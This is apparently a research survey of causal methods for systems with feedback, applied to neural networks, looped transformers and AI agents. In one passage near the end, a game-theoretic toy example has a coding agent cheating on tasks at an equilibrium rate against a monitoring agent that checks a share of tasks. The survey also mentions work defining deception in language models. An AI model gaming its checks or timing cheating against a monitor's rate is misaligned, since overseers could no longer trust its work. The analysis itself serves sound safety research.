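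Mooij and colleagues prove that intervening on a dynamical system and then deriving the equations for its settled state gives the same model as deriving those equations first and then intervening on them. The proof requires each variable to settle at a single value when its direct causes are held constant, in both the original system and the changed one. The model's solution describes what happens only if the whole system also settles at the same state from every starting point after the intervention. The theory covers only interventions that last forever, so it cannot represent a one-time intervention.

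The equations contain no information about speed, so the causal model would be the same if both the room and the heater responded ten times as fast.

Some systems never settle. In a standard model of rabbits and wolves, with all constants set to 1, the number of rabbits R grows at the rate R(1 − W) and the number of wolves W at the rate W(R − 1). The two populations circle around the equilibrium R = W = 1 indefinitely. Mooij and colleagues state that if a ranger keeps the number of wolves fixed, the rabbits die out for almost any number of wolves, but their equation implies this only if there are enough wolves. R = 0 is the only equilibrium both when W = 2 and when W = 0.5, but the rabbits die out in the first case and multiply without limit in the second.

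### Intervening before or after settling

A small change to the heater makes the order of the two operations matter. Suppose its power now rises for as long as the room is colder than 20 degrees:

- rate of change of H = 20 − T

The room settles at exactly 20 degrees with H = 15. If the weather gets colder, the heater puts out more heat and the room returns to 20.

Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, asks whether it makes a difference to intervene before or after a system settles. For the settling, Dash uses an operation that Iwasaki and Simon introduced in 1994, which derives the causal relations of the settled system from those of the moving one. These relations can differ. In the settled room, the equation 20 − T = 0 contains only the temperature, so the thermostat's setting appears to determine the temperature, and the temperature and the weather appear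 to determine the heating. The two orders then give different answers:

| Intervention | Settle, then intervene | Intervene, then settle |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the heating at 10 | The room stays at 20 degrees | The room falls to 15 degrees |
| Hold the room at 18 degrees | The heating settles at 13 | The heating rises without limit |

The right-hand column shows what would happen in a real room. Dash proves that there is a class of systems, all containing feedback, in which holding certain variables fixed makes the system unstable, as in the second row.

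The same problem affects models learned from data. Dash simulated systems such as a gas under a piston and found that models learned from their settled states wrongly predicted the effects of interventions when the two orders disagreed. A simulated bathtub had four correct causal structures, and Dash recovered each one by changing the time between measurements.

Keeping the labels prevents the wrong predictions. The equation 20 − T = 0 came from the heater, so holding the heating at 10 removes that equation and leaves T = H + 5 = 15. Holding the room at 18 keeps the heater's equation, which becomes 20 − 18 = 0. This contradiction correctly shows that there is no settled state. But the third step of the recipe fails because H does not occur in the heater's equation, so the equation cannot be solved for H. The heater has a self-cycle, like the market price in the previous section.

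Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, disputes that the settled model is defective. Some systems have two incompatible causal models, one for when an experimenter fixes a certain variable and one for when the experimenter lets it vary, and Weinberger sees no reason to prefer either. This defence is fair for someone who only wants to predict the effect of the weather or the thermostat's setting. It is less useful to an interpretability researcher, who usually wants to patch the variable that the settled model gets wrong.

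### A unique equilibrium that repels

Even with the right labels, a model with a single solution may describe a state that the loop moves away from. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, separate two conditions for a linear loop h(t+1) = A h(t) + b. The loop has exactly one fixed point if I − A has an inverse, meaning that no eigenvalue of A equals 1. It converges to that point from every start if the spectral radius of A is below 1, which is a stronger condition.

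Consider the equations

- X = 2Y + e1
- Y = −X + e2

with e1 = 1 and e2 = 0. Substituting the second into the first gives X = −2X + 1, so X = 1/3 and Y = −1/3. This is the only solution, and the model is also simple in the sense of Bongers and colleagues, so it has exactly one solution after any intervention too. Now suppose a program starts both variables at 0 and updates them simultaneously:

| Pass | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
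|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −5 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 5 |

The spectral radius is √2, or about 1.41, so the distance from the solution doubles every two passes.

The equilibrium model correctly predicts this loop's values under some patches, but not without a patch. If a researcher holds X at 1/3, Y moves to −1/3 on the next pass and stays there, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that this patch changes nothing, since X is already 1/3 in the solution. In the program, however, Y on pass 8 is 5 without the patch and −1/3 with it, because the patch stops the feedback that was driving the variables apart.

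A program that updates its variables differently can settle even though the equations are the same. If each variable moves only a quarter of the way to its new value on each pass, the spectral radius falls to 0.83 and the program converges to 1/3 and −1/3. A researcher therefore has to know the update rule as well as the equations to tell whether the loop will settle.

Desai and colleagues warn that a loop's long-run average can match an equilibrium model even when every measurement is far from the equilibrium. For example, the loop h(t+1) = 2 − h(t), started at 0, alternates between 0 and 2 forever. Its average is 1, which is also its fixed point, but the loop never reaches that value.

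Random fluctuations are a better sign than the fixed point that a loop is about to stop settling. In one of their examples, each pass of a digital controller multiplies the state by 0.5 − K and adds noise with variance 1, where K is the strength of the correction. The fixed point is 0 for every positive K, so it gives no warning. As K rises from 1 to 1.49, the factor goes from −0.5 to −0.99 and the variance of the state rises from 1.33 to 50.3. At K = 1.5 the loop stops settling.

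A nonlinear loop can have more than one attracting fixed point for the same input. A network that stores one bit has two, so its equilibrium equations don't determine which one it is at.

### Deep equilibrium models

Some neural networks produce a settled state by design. A deep equilibrium model, a type of network introduced in *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019), has one block of layers f and uses as its representation of an input x a state z\* that satisfies

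z\* = f(z\*, x)

The software can look for z\* by running the block repeatedly, but it usually uses a root-finding method to search for a state where f(z, x) − z is zero. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (Bai, Koltun and Kolter, 2021) points out that such a method can find a fixed point even where repeated passes would diverge or oscillate. The model's output may therefore come from a state that running the block repeatedly would never reach.

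The intermediate states must also be interpreted differently, since they are steps of the search. Georgiev, Liò and Buffelli (2024), in *The Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoner*, trained such models on tasks like sorting and finding shortest paths, where running the usual algorithm further does not change a finished solution. On lists of 64 numbers, four times as long as any in training, their model placed 85% of the numbers correctly, compared with 63% for a similar recurrent network. They stress that one step of the search need not match one step of any known algorithm. They suspect that the model sorts many numbers in parallel but have not shown this.

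A deep equilibrium model can also fail to reach its equilibrium. Bai and colleagues report that the search for it gets harder during training and can take more than three times as many steps by the end of training. Software therefore often stops the search after a maximum number of steps, whether or not it has converged. This limit would affect some inputs more than others. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) note in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* that the number of passes depends partly on the difficulty of the input. In their circular networks, some images reached the right prediction only after tens of passes. Before interpreting z\*, a researcher should check that f(z\*, x) − z\* is close to zero for the input in question.

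### Attribution at a fixed point

A settled state allows a researcher to calculate the effect of an input without going through the passes. If x changes slightly, z\* has to change so that the equation still holds. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

dz\*/dx = (∂f/∂z)(dz\*/dx) + ∂f/∂x

and collecting the terms with dz\*/dx gives

dz\*/dx = (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x

with every derivative taken at z\*. In the loop h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + x, ∂f/∂z is 0.5 and ∂f/∂x is 1, so the result is 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

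Unrolling the loop for four passes gives 1.875, as in the first section, and ten passes give 1.998. If the model runs until it settles, 2 is the correct value, but if it stops after four passes, 2 is about 7% too high. In general, the unrolled sum approaches the formula's result only if the spectral radius of ∂f/∂z is below 1.

The formula also returns a number when the loop doesn't settle. For the equations with X and Y, it gives 1/3 as the effect of e1 on X. In the program that updates both variables simultaneously, raising e1 by 1 changes X by −5 after eight passes, so the formula's answer has the wrong sign.

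The same inverse matrix predicts the effect of steering. If a researcher adds a small vector v after every pass, the settled state moves by (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ v.

Inverting a matrix with thousands of rows is expensive, so software avoids it. Let c be the gradient of some output, such as the score of a word, with respect to z\*. The software solves

u = u (∂f/∂z) + c

for u and multiplies the result by ∂f/∂x. This requires no record of the individual passes, which is why the method uses little memory. The result is usually approximate, and McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025), in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, say that approximate gradients often make training unstable. They propose a design whose gradients are exact. For attribution, a researcher could check a score by changing the input slightly and solving for the new fixed point.

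This formula is an established tool for training. It doesn't seem to be an established interpretability method, although some researchers may have used it that way. Analyzing recurrent networks near their fixed points is closely related, since it uses the same derivatives to find out what a network remembers. But when a network holds a quantity along a line of fixed points, ∂f/∂z has an eigenvalue of 1, so I − ∂f/∂z has no inverse and the formula doesn't apply.

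### What bubble sort loses

The bubble-sort example from Geiger and colleagues shows what a researcher gives up by describing a process through its final state. By swapping neighbours, the algorithm turns the list 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3 on its first pass and into 1, 2, 3 on its second, after which the list stays the same. Geiger and colleagues simplify the causal model of this process in three steps:

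1. They remove the variables for individual comparisons and for the number being carried along the list. Only the list after each pass remains.
2. They merge all the later values at each position into one variable. In the example, the variable for the first position has the value 2, 1, 1, … and the one for the second position has the value 1, 2, 2, …. These histories constrain each other in both directions, so the graph now has cycles.
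3. They replace each history by the number it settles at. The model now simply maps an unsorted list to a sorted one.

The first step discards how each pass works. The second keeps all the numbers but drops the separate variable for each pass, so a researcher has to treat an intervention on the second pass alone as a change to a whole history. The third discards the number of passes and the path. The final model would be the same for any other correct sorting algorithm, including the kind of parallel algorithm that Georgiev and colleagues suspect. Testing this model could show that a network sorts, but not that it uses bubble sort.

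The final state also depends on the starting state, because every sorted list is a fixed point. Another pass would change neither 1, 2, 3 nor 4, 5, 6, and only the original list determines which of them is the answer. Geiger and colleagues keep the original list as a separate variable. Blom and Mooij (2018), in *Generalized Structural Causal Models*, argue that ordinary structural causal models generally can't fully describe equilibria that depend on the starting state, and propose a more general kind of model for them.

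One-time interventions can then have lasting effects. Overwriting the 3 with a 7 makes the result 1, 2, 7, however many passes follow, although if someone only swaps two numbers after the first pass, later passes restore the order and the result is the same. The final model has no variable for either change.

### Looped transformers that settle

Of the looped transformers studied in detail, Huginn is the best candidate for an equilibrium model. Almost all of its tokens reach a fixed point, and it receives the text again on every pass. When Wang and Reid replaced the injected text partway through a run, the answer always changed to fit the new text, as it would in a loop with one attracting state for each input. This evidence is limited because the experiment used few prompts and compared only answers, not whole states.

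Each of Huginn's four core layers settles at its own state, so the equilibrium model would have four variables in a ring, each produced by the one before it. If a researcher patches a layer's whole output at every pass, this breaks the loop, and the patched value determines the other three states. A patch to only one direction or one token leaves part of the loop running, so the researcher has to check that it settles again. Desai and colleagues make the same point about engineered systems, where holding one variable in a loop fixed can make the rest more or less stable.

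Before using such a model, a researcher could run Huginn from several random starting states, with and without the patch, and compare the states each layer reaches. To use the attribution formula, the researcher would also need the derivatives of the entire loop at the settled state. The published spectral radius covers only one matrix, so it can't replace them.

An equilibrium model of Huginn could describe how the text and sustained steering affect the answer. It could not show on which pass "Tokyo" becomes readable or explain why two numbers swap ranks around the sixth pass. It also predicts that a one-time patch has no effect, which may be wrong if the patch comes shortly before the last pass. It cannot give a correct value for the few tokens whose states orbit instead of settling.

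### Looped transformers that drift

Ouro normally stops after four passes, and the smaller version keeps drifting if it runs longer. The attribution formula would therefore describe a state the model isn't in when it produces its answer.

More basically, Ouro can't have a single attracting state because it receives the text only as its starting state. If every starting state led to the same final state, the text would be lost, as the input was in the small loop without repeated input in the first section. A loop without input injection has to stop before it settles, or have many possible final states, as bubble sort does. In either case, a model that keeps only the settled state leaves out something that determines the answer.

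Ouro's predictions settle before its states do, usually by the third pass. Treating the prediction as a settled variable would summarize the output but would not give a causal model of the loop, because two states that lead to the same prediction can respond differently to a patch. Ouro runs only four passes, so unrolling the loop is practical.

### Agents that act through text

An agent's full state can't settle while its history keeps growing. Sampling is another difficulty, because an equilibrium model draws noise once and keeps it fixed, whereas an agent draws new noise for every token. In the loop x = 0.5x + 1 + e, where e has mean 0 and variance 1, the equilibrium equation gives x = 2 + 2e, which has a variance of 4. If the loop draws a new e on every pass, the variance of x settles at 1.33. The average is 2 in both cases, so a researcher who checked only averages would miss the error.

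A summary of the agent's behaviour, such as how often it cooperates, may still settle into a stable distribution. An equilibrium model applies only if that distribution is the same from different starting points. The repeated games in which identical settings led to both high and low cooperation suggest that it sometimes differs. Actions that the agent can't undo, such as sending an email, also make the outcome depend on what the agent did earlier.

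The agent's surroundings must also change slowly enough for the loop to settle. Desai and colleagues quantify this for a supervisor that adjusts a line of automated vehicles. When the supervisor was about 5 times slower than the vehicles' own controls, treating those controls as settled predicted its rate of response to within 1%, but predicting the variance of its adjustments to within 10% required it to be about 76 times slower. If people edit the same files while a coding agent works, an equilibrium model may similarly describe the agent's average behaviour well but its variability badly.

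Some agents resemble the heater that keeps increasing its power until the room reaches 20 degrees. Suppose a coding agent edits a program until all the tests pass. In logs of finished runs, the test score is always 100%, however hard the bug was, and only the number of edits reflects the difficulty. Desai and colleagues similarly conclude that a controller's regulated quantity carries no information about long-run disturbances, so an observer should look at the control effort instead.

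A causal model fitted to these logs would imply that neither the difficulty nor the number of edits affects the score. That is correct as long as the agent decides when to stop. But if a researcher limits the agent to ten edits, the score will depend on the difficulty, just as the room's temperature depends on the weather once someone holds the heating constant. If the researcher makes the test tool report a failure every time, the agent may keep editing until something else stops it.

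## Causal methods that keep the order of events

Some causal methods track the order of events, so they don't need to assume that feedback settles. This lets them handle an agent whose history keeps growing or a network that keeps oscillating, which equilibrium models don't suit. Several of these methods come from medical statistics, where a patient's treatment and health influence each other for years.

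### The g-formula

The physician James Robins developed the g-formula in 1986 to study dangerous workplaces. Workers who become ill often leave their jobs, which ends their exposure to the hazard. *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* shows that standard analyses could therefore underestimate the harm whether or not they adjusted for leaving the job. Using the g-formula, Robins found that arsenic raised copper smelter workers' mortality from lung cancer and from all causes, effects that standard analyses had missed.

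An agent's logs have the same structure, because the result of each action influences the next action. Suppose a coding agent runs a program with either detailed or basic logging, then either patches the code or asks a person for help. Detailed logging produces a helpful log entry with probability 0.8, and basic logging does so with probability 0.3. A patch succeeds with probability 0.9 if there is a helpful entry and 0.4 if there isn't.

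A researcher wants to know how much detailed logging would help if the agent always patched the code. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, give the formula for two actions, a₁ and a₂, with a result l between them:

P(success | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ P(success | a₁, l, a₂) × P(l | a₁)

The sum runs over the possible results, which here are a helpful entry and no helpful entry:

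- Detailed logging: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80
- Basic logging: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

The effect of detailed logging is therefore 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. Comparing runs with the same log entry would show no effect, because detailed logging helps only by producing a helpful entry. A patch succeeds with probability 0.9 after a helpful entry and 0.4 without one, whichever logging the agent used.

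Ignoring the entry also biases the comparison. Suppose the agent patches the code 75% of the time after a helpful entry and 25% without one. Among the runs with a patch, the success rate is 0.86 after detailed logging and 0.68 after basic logging, a difference of only 0.18. The agent usually asked for help when it had no helpful entry, so the runs with a patch leave out many cases in which basic logging would have led to a failed patch.

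Comparing runs with the same result can also create an effect where none exists, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns. Suppose instead that half of all bugs are easy, and that a helpful entry appears if the bug is easy or the logging is detailed. Patches fix 90% of easy bugs and 30% of hard ones, whatever the logging. Among runs with a helpful entry, patches succeed 90% of the time after basic logging, because all those bugs are easy, but 60% after detailed logging. The g-formula correctly gives 60% for both kinds of logging, even if nobody recorded how hard the bugs were.

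### What the g-formula needs from an agent's logs

The g-formula requires each action to be as good as random once the researcher knows the earlier actions and results. In medicine this assumption is often doubtful, because a doctor may act on something that nobody wrote down. It is easier to meet with a language-model agent, because the agent's context and the random draws determine its action, and a complete log contains the context. But no two long runs have the same context, so the researcher must reduce it to a few features, such as whether there was a helpful entry. If the agent also patches more often when the error message suggests an easy bug, leaving that feature out biases the result.

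The logs must also contain the actions the researcher is asking about. If the agent always asks for help when it has no helpful entry, the researcher can't learn from the logs how well a patch would work in that situation. *Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness* (2026) states the general requirement that the policy under study share support with the policy that produced the data. This becomes a practical problem in long runs. If an agent takes the desired action half the time at each of ten steps, only about one run in 1,024 follows the whole sequence.

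*Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* explains that weighting each run by the inverse of the probability of the agent's actions gives the same answer as the formula. In 100 runs with detailed logging, the agent would patch the code in 60 of the 80 runs with a helpful entry and 5 of the 20 without one. With weights of 1/0.75 and 1/0.25, these patched runs count as 80 and 20, the original totals, and the weighted success rate is 0.80. A language model's own probabilities could supply the weights, but this is difficult because many different texts can lead to the same patch.

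The formula also works for rules that make the second action depend on the result of the first. Suppose the agent patches the code only if it has a helpful entry and otherwise asks for help, which succeeds 60% of the time. Success is then 0.84 with detailed logging and 0.69 with basic logging, so detailed logging adds only 0.15. Because the effect of an early action depends on what the agent does later, researchers who report such an effect should state which later behaviour they assumed.

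When there are many possible results, researchers have to estimate the two probabilities in the formula with statistical models, which can produce a false effect. In the example with easy and hard bugs, the logging changes both the chance of a helpful entry and the success rate among runs with a helpful entry, and the two changes cancel exactly. Simple regression models usually can't reproduce this cancellation. Richardson and Rotnitzky explain that with enough data, an analysis based on them will then report an effect that doesn't exist. Robins called this the null paradox and developed other methods to avoid it.

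Research on agents shows why grouping runs by what happened in them is risky. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews studies of agents that can retrieve written instructions, called skills. In one study, agents succeeded more often in runs where they retrieved a skill than in runs where they didn't, but the tasks in the two groups differed substantially in difficulty. On the tasks where they retrieved a skill, agents did worse than in paired runs with skills switched off.

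Even the paired comparison can mislead. Suppose a skill has no effect, and an agent retrieves it only when a run is going badly, which happens half of the time. If those runs succeed 30% of the time and the others 70%, the paired runs without the skill succeed 50% of the time. The skill then seems to reduce success by 20 percentage points, because all the runs that used it were going badly, but only half of the paired runs were.

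*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) proposes using the g-formula to estimate how each step in a language model's reasoning affects the final output, but leaves this to future work. Its controller chooses an action at each step and could do so at random, which would satisfy the first requirement by design. No completed study seems to have applied the g-formula to an AI agent. Researchers who can replay a run need the method less because they can change the action directly, but it could be useful for logs of events that nobody can repeat, such as an agent's work in a customer's mailbox.

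### Variables that are whole time courses

The g-formula treats every action and result as a separate variable, which becomes unwieldy in a long run. A dynamic structural causal model has far fewer variables, because each one is a quantity's whole time course. In *Dynamic Structural Causal Models*, Boeken and Mooij (2024) don't allow any equation to make a variable's value at one moment depend on later values of the others.

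Such a model can have a cycle even if the loop never settles. The earlier three-variable example had no equilibrium with X fixed at 0, but if Y and Z respond to each other with a delay of one step, their starting values determine exactly one time course for each. In continuous time, Boeken and Mooij (2026) prove in *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* that a broad class of systems has a unique solution if, among other conditions, the rates of change don't react too sharply to the variables. This paper also corrects several results from the earlier paper.

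One example is a ring of three genes in the bacterium *E. coli*. Each gene's protein suppresses the next gene, so the protein levels rise and fall in turn. Switching off the first gene throughout the experiment lets the second gene's protein reach high levels, which suppresses the third gene. If the first gene is off only for the first half, the usual rhythm returns afterwards. One model can represent both experiments because the researcher can split each time course into intervals and intervene on one of them.

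An interpretability researcher could use the same approach to distinguish steering an agent for its first 20 turns from steering it for the whole run. Boeken and Mooij prove that the arrows keep the causal meaning they have in simple cyclic models if every subset of the time courses has a unique solution.

The graph may be misleading if the researcher measures too rarely. In an extended version of the gene network, the second gene also suppresses a fluorescent protein. The levels of the first gene's protein and the fluorescent protein are independent given the complete time course of the second gene's protein, but may not be given only three measurements of it, because the unmeasured values still connect them. A variable may also respond to a change and recover between two measurements, which hides the effect. The same could happen if a researcher saves an agent's memory only once per turn.

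Learning such a graph from data requires many complete recordings and a test of whether whole time courses are independent, which Boeken and Mooij describe as a main bottleneck. They give no AI example and leave validation on real systems to future work.

### Local independence graphs

Some logs consist mainly of events, such as messages, file changes and failed tests. *Graphical Models for Marked Point Processes based on Local Independence* (Didelez, 2007) represents this kind of data as a graph with one node for each type of event. An arrow from A to B means that the current rate of B events depends on past A events, even when we know the past of B and all the other types. If it doesn't, B is locally independent of A given the others.

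Suppose a reviewing agent comments at a rate of six per hour when the latest test has failed and one per hour otherwise. If the coding agent's chat messages don't change these rates, the comments are locally independent of the messages given the test history. Local independence concerns only the next instant, so the messages may still affect later comments indirectly, for instance by leading someone to make a code change that causes a test to fail.

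The relation can also hold in only one direction. Didelez cites a study in which menopause raised the rate of a skin disease, but the disease didn't change the rate of menopause. Where influence runs both ways, the graph has an arrow in each direction, so it can contain cycles.

Later work made the graphs more useful when some information is missing. *Markov equivalence of marginalized local independence graphs* (2018) extends them to unobserved processes, and *Graphical criteria for the identification of marginal causal effects* (2022) uses them to determine when a causal effect can be identified from data.

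Didelez assumes that no two events happen at exactly the same time. Computer logs that round times to the nearest second would often violate this assumption, so researchers need precise timestamps. An arrow between A and B doesn't establish causation, because an unrecorded event may influence both.

### Transfer entropy and directed information

Transfer entropy measures in bits how much the past of one series helps to predict the next value of another:

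TE(X → Y) = H(next Y | past Y) − H(next Y | past Y, past X)

where H is the average uncertainty that remains. Directed information adds up a similar quantity over a whole run:

I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁, …, Xₜ ; Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁)

Each term is the information that X's values up to time t provide about Y at time t, beyond what Y's own past provides. Unlike transfer entropy, it includes X's current value.

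Both quantities measure prediction, which can differ from the effect of an intervention. Suppose two agents read the same feed, which shows a random 0 or 1 every minute. Agent A repeats each number after one minute and agent B repeats it after two. A's past then predicts B's next number perfectly, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit per step. But B never reads A's output, so changing that output would not affect B.

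Transfer entropy can also miss a real causal influence. Suppose B copies A, but A always alternates between 0 and 1. B's own past is enough to predict its next number, so the transfer entropy from A to B is zero, even though changing A's output would change B's.

The size of the measure can be misleading too. If B copies A and A produces 1 at random half of the time, the transfer entropy is 1 bit per step. If A produces 1 only 1% of the time, the transfer entropy falls to 0.08 bits, even though intervening on A has the same effect on B in both cases.

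Prediction is better evidence of causation when the researcher has recorded all the common causes. Economists say that one series Granger-causes a second if adding the first's history improves predictions of the second that already use the histories of all the other series, including the second's own. Boeken and Mooij prove that, for the systems they study, Granger causation implies a path of arrows from the first variable to the second if there are no hidden common causes. The converse also requires that every independence in the data follow from the graph, a condition that the alternating agent violates. Even when both conditions hold, the result does not give the size of the effect.

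Both measures need a lot of data. Two binary series with a history of ten values each already have about a million possible combined pasts. In 2012, Joschka Boedecker and others used transfer entropy to study how information moves through randomly connected recurrent networks. Such a study can suggest which connections to test, but testing them requires an intervention.

### Several agents that respond to one another

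If researchers change one agent's incentives, other agents may change their policies in response. Causal games, which Lewis Hammond and others developed further in 2023, add nodes to the graph for the agents' policies and the game's rules. Arrows between these nodes show which rules matter when an agent chooses its policy.

Suppose a coding agent gains 1 point for cheating on a task if it goes uncaught, but loses 3 if a monitoring agent catches it. The monitor loses 1 point for each check and gains 5 for catching a cheat. At equilibrium, the monitor checks 25% of tasks and the coder cheats on 20%, and neither can do better by changing only its own policy.

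Researchers now raise the penalty from 3 points to 9. The result depends on who can adapt:

- If neither policy can change, the coder still cheats on 20% of tasks.
- If only the coder can adapt, it stops cheating, because checks on 25% of tasks are now enough to deter it.
- If both can adapt, the monitor checks only 10% of tasks at the new equilibrium, and the coder again cheats on 20%.

An experiment that keeps the monitor's policy fixed would therefore greatly overestimate the long-run benefit of the penalty. In AI safety research, Francis Rhys Ward and others also used causal games in 2023 to define deception, and applied the definition to language models.

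Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, combine a game with a cyclic causal model. Their method no longer follows the order of events, because it recalculates the equilibrium after every intervention. Suppose two agents share a computer, and each prefers to run 10 jobs minus half the number that the other runs. At equilibrium, both run 6.67 jobs on average. The theory allows four kinds of intervention:

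- **Fix an action:** if the first agent has to run 4 jobs, the second runs 8.
- **Change a payoff:** if a fee lowers the first agent's preference to 7 minus half of the other's jobs, the first runs 2.67 and the second 8.67.
- **Change the players:** if the second agent leaves, the first runs 10.
- **Change the selection rule:** this changes which equilibrium the agents reach if there are several, so here it has no effect.

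The equilibrium in this example is unique because each agent offsets only half of any change by the other. If each agent instead took all the capacity that the other left, any division of the 10 jobs would be an equilibrium. The main results assume a unique solution both before and after the intervention. Models with several equilibria need a selection rule and further conditions. This could be a serious limitation for language-model agents, since copies of the same model playing the same repeated game sometimes ended up cooperating often and sometimes rarely.

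Dadgostari and Nazemi also study systems that a researcher observes only through unknown sensors. This resembles interpretability, where activations may mix several concepts in an unknown way. They prove that in stable linear systems with two or more variables and no self-effects, observation alone leaves the interactions completely undetermined if both the connections and the sensors are unknown. Under further conditions, including noise that isn't normally distributed, interventions can reveal the interactions, but researchers must intervene on every variable, or on all but one if the remaining variable directly affects all the others.

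| Method | Question | Data or knowledge needed | Use on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-formula | How would runs end under a chosen sequence or rule? | Many logged runs, with the features that influence both the actions and the outcome | Proposed for reasoning steps, but no completed study seems to exist |
| Dynamic structural causal model | How does changing all or part of one time course affect another? | The equations, or many complete recordings | None in Boeken and Mooij's papers |
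| Local independence graph | Which past events change the rate of other events? | Precise times of all relevant events | None in Didelez's examples, which come from medicine |
| Transfer entropy and directed information | How much does one series help to predict another? | Long recordings or many runs | Transfer entropy in random recurrent networks |
| Causal game | How do agents adapt to a change in the rules? | Payoffs, and what each agent knows when it acts | Defining deception |
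| Equilibrium causal game | Which equilibrium follows an intervention? | Payoffs or measured responses, and usually a unique equilibrium | Mainly theory so far, with tests that include a model of an electricity market |
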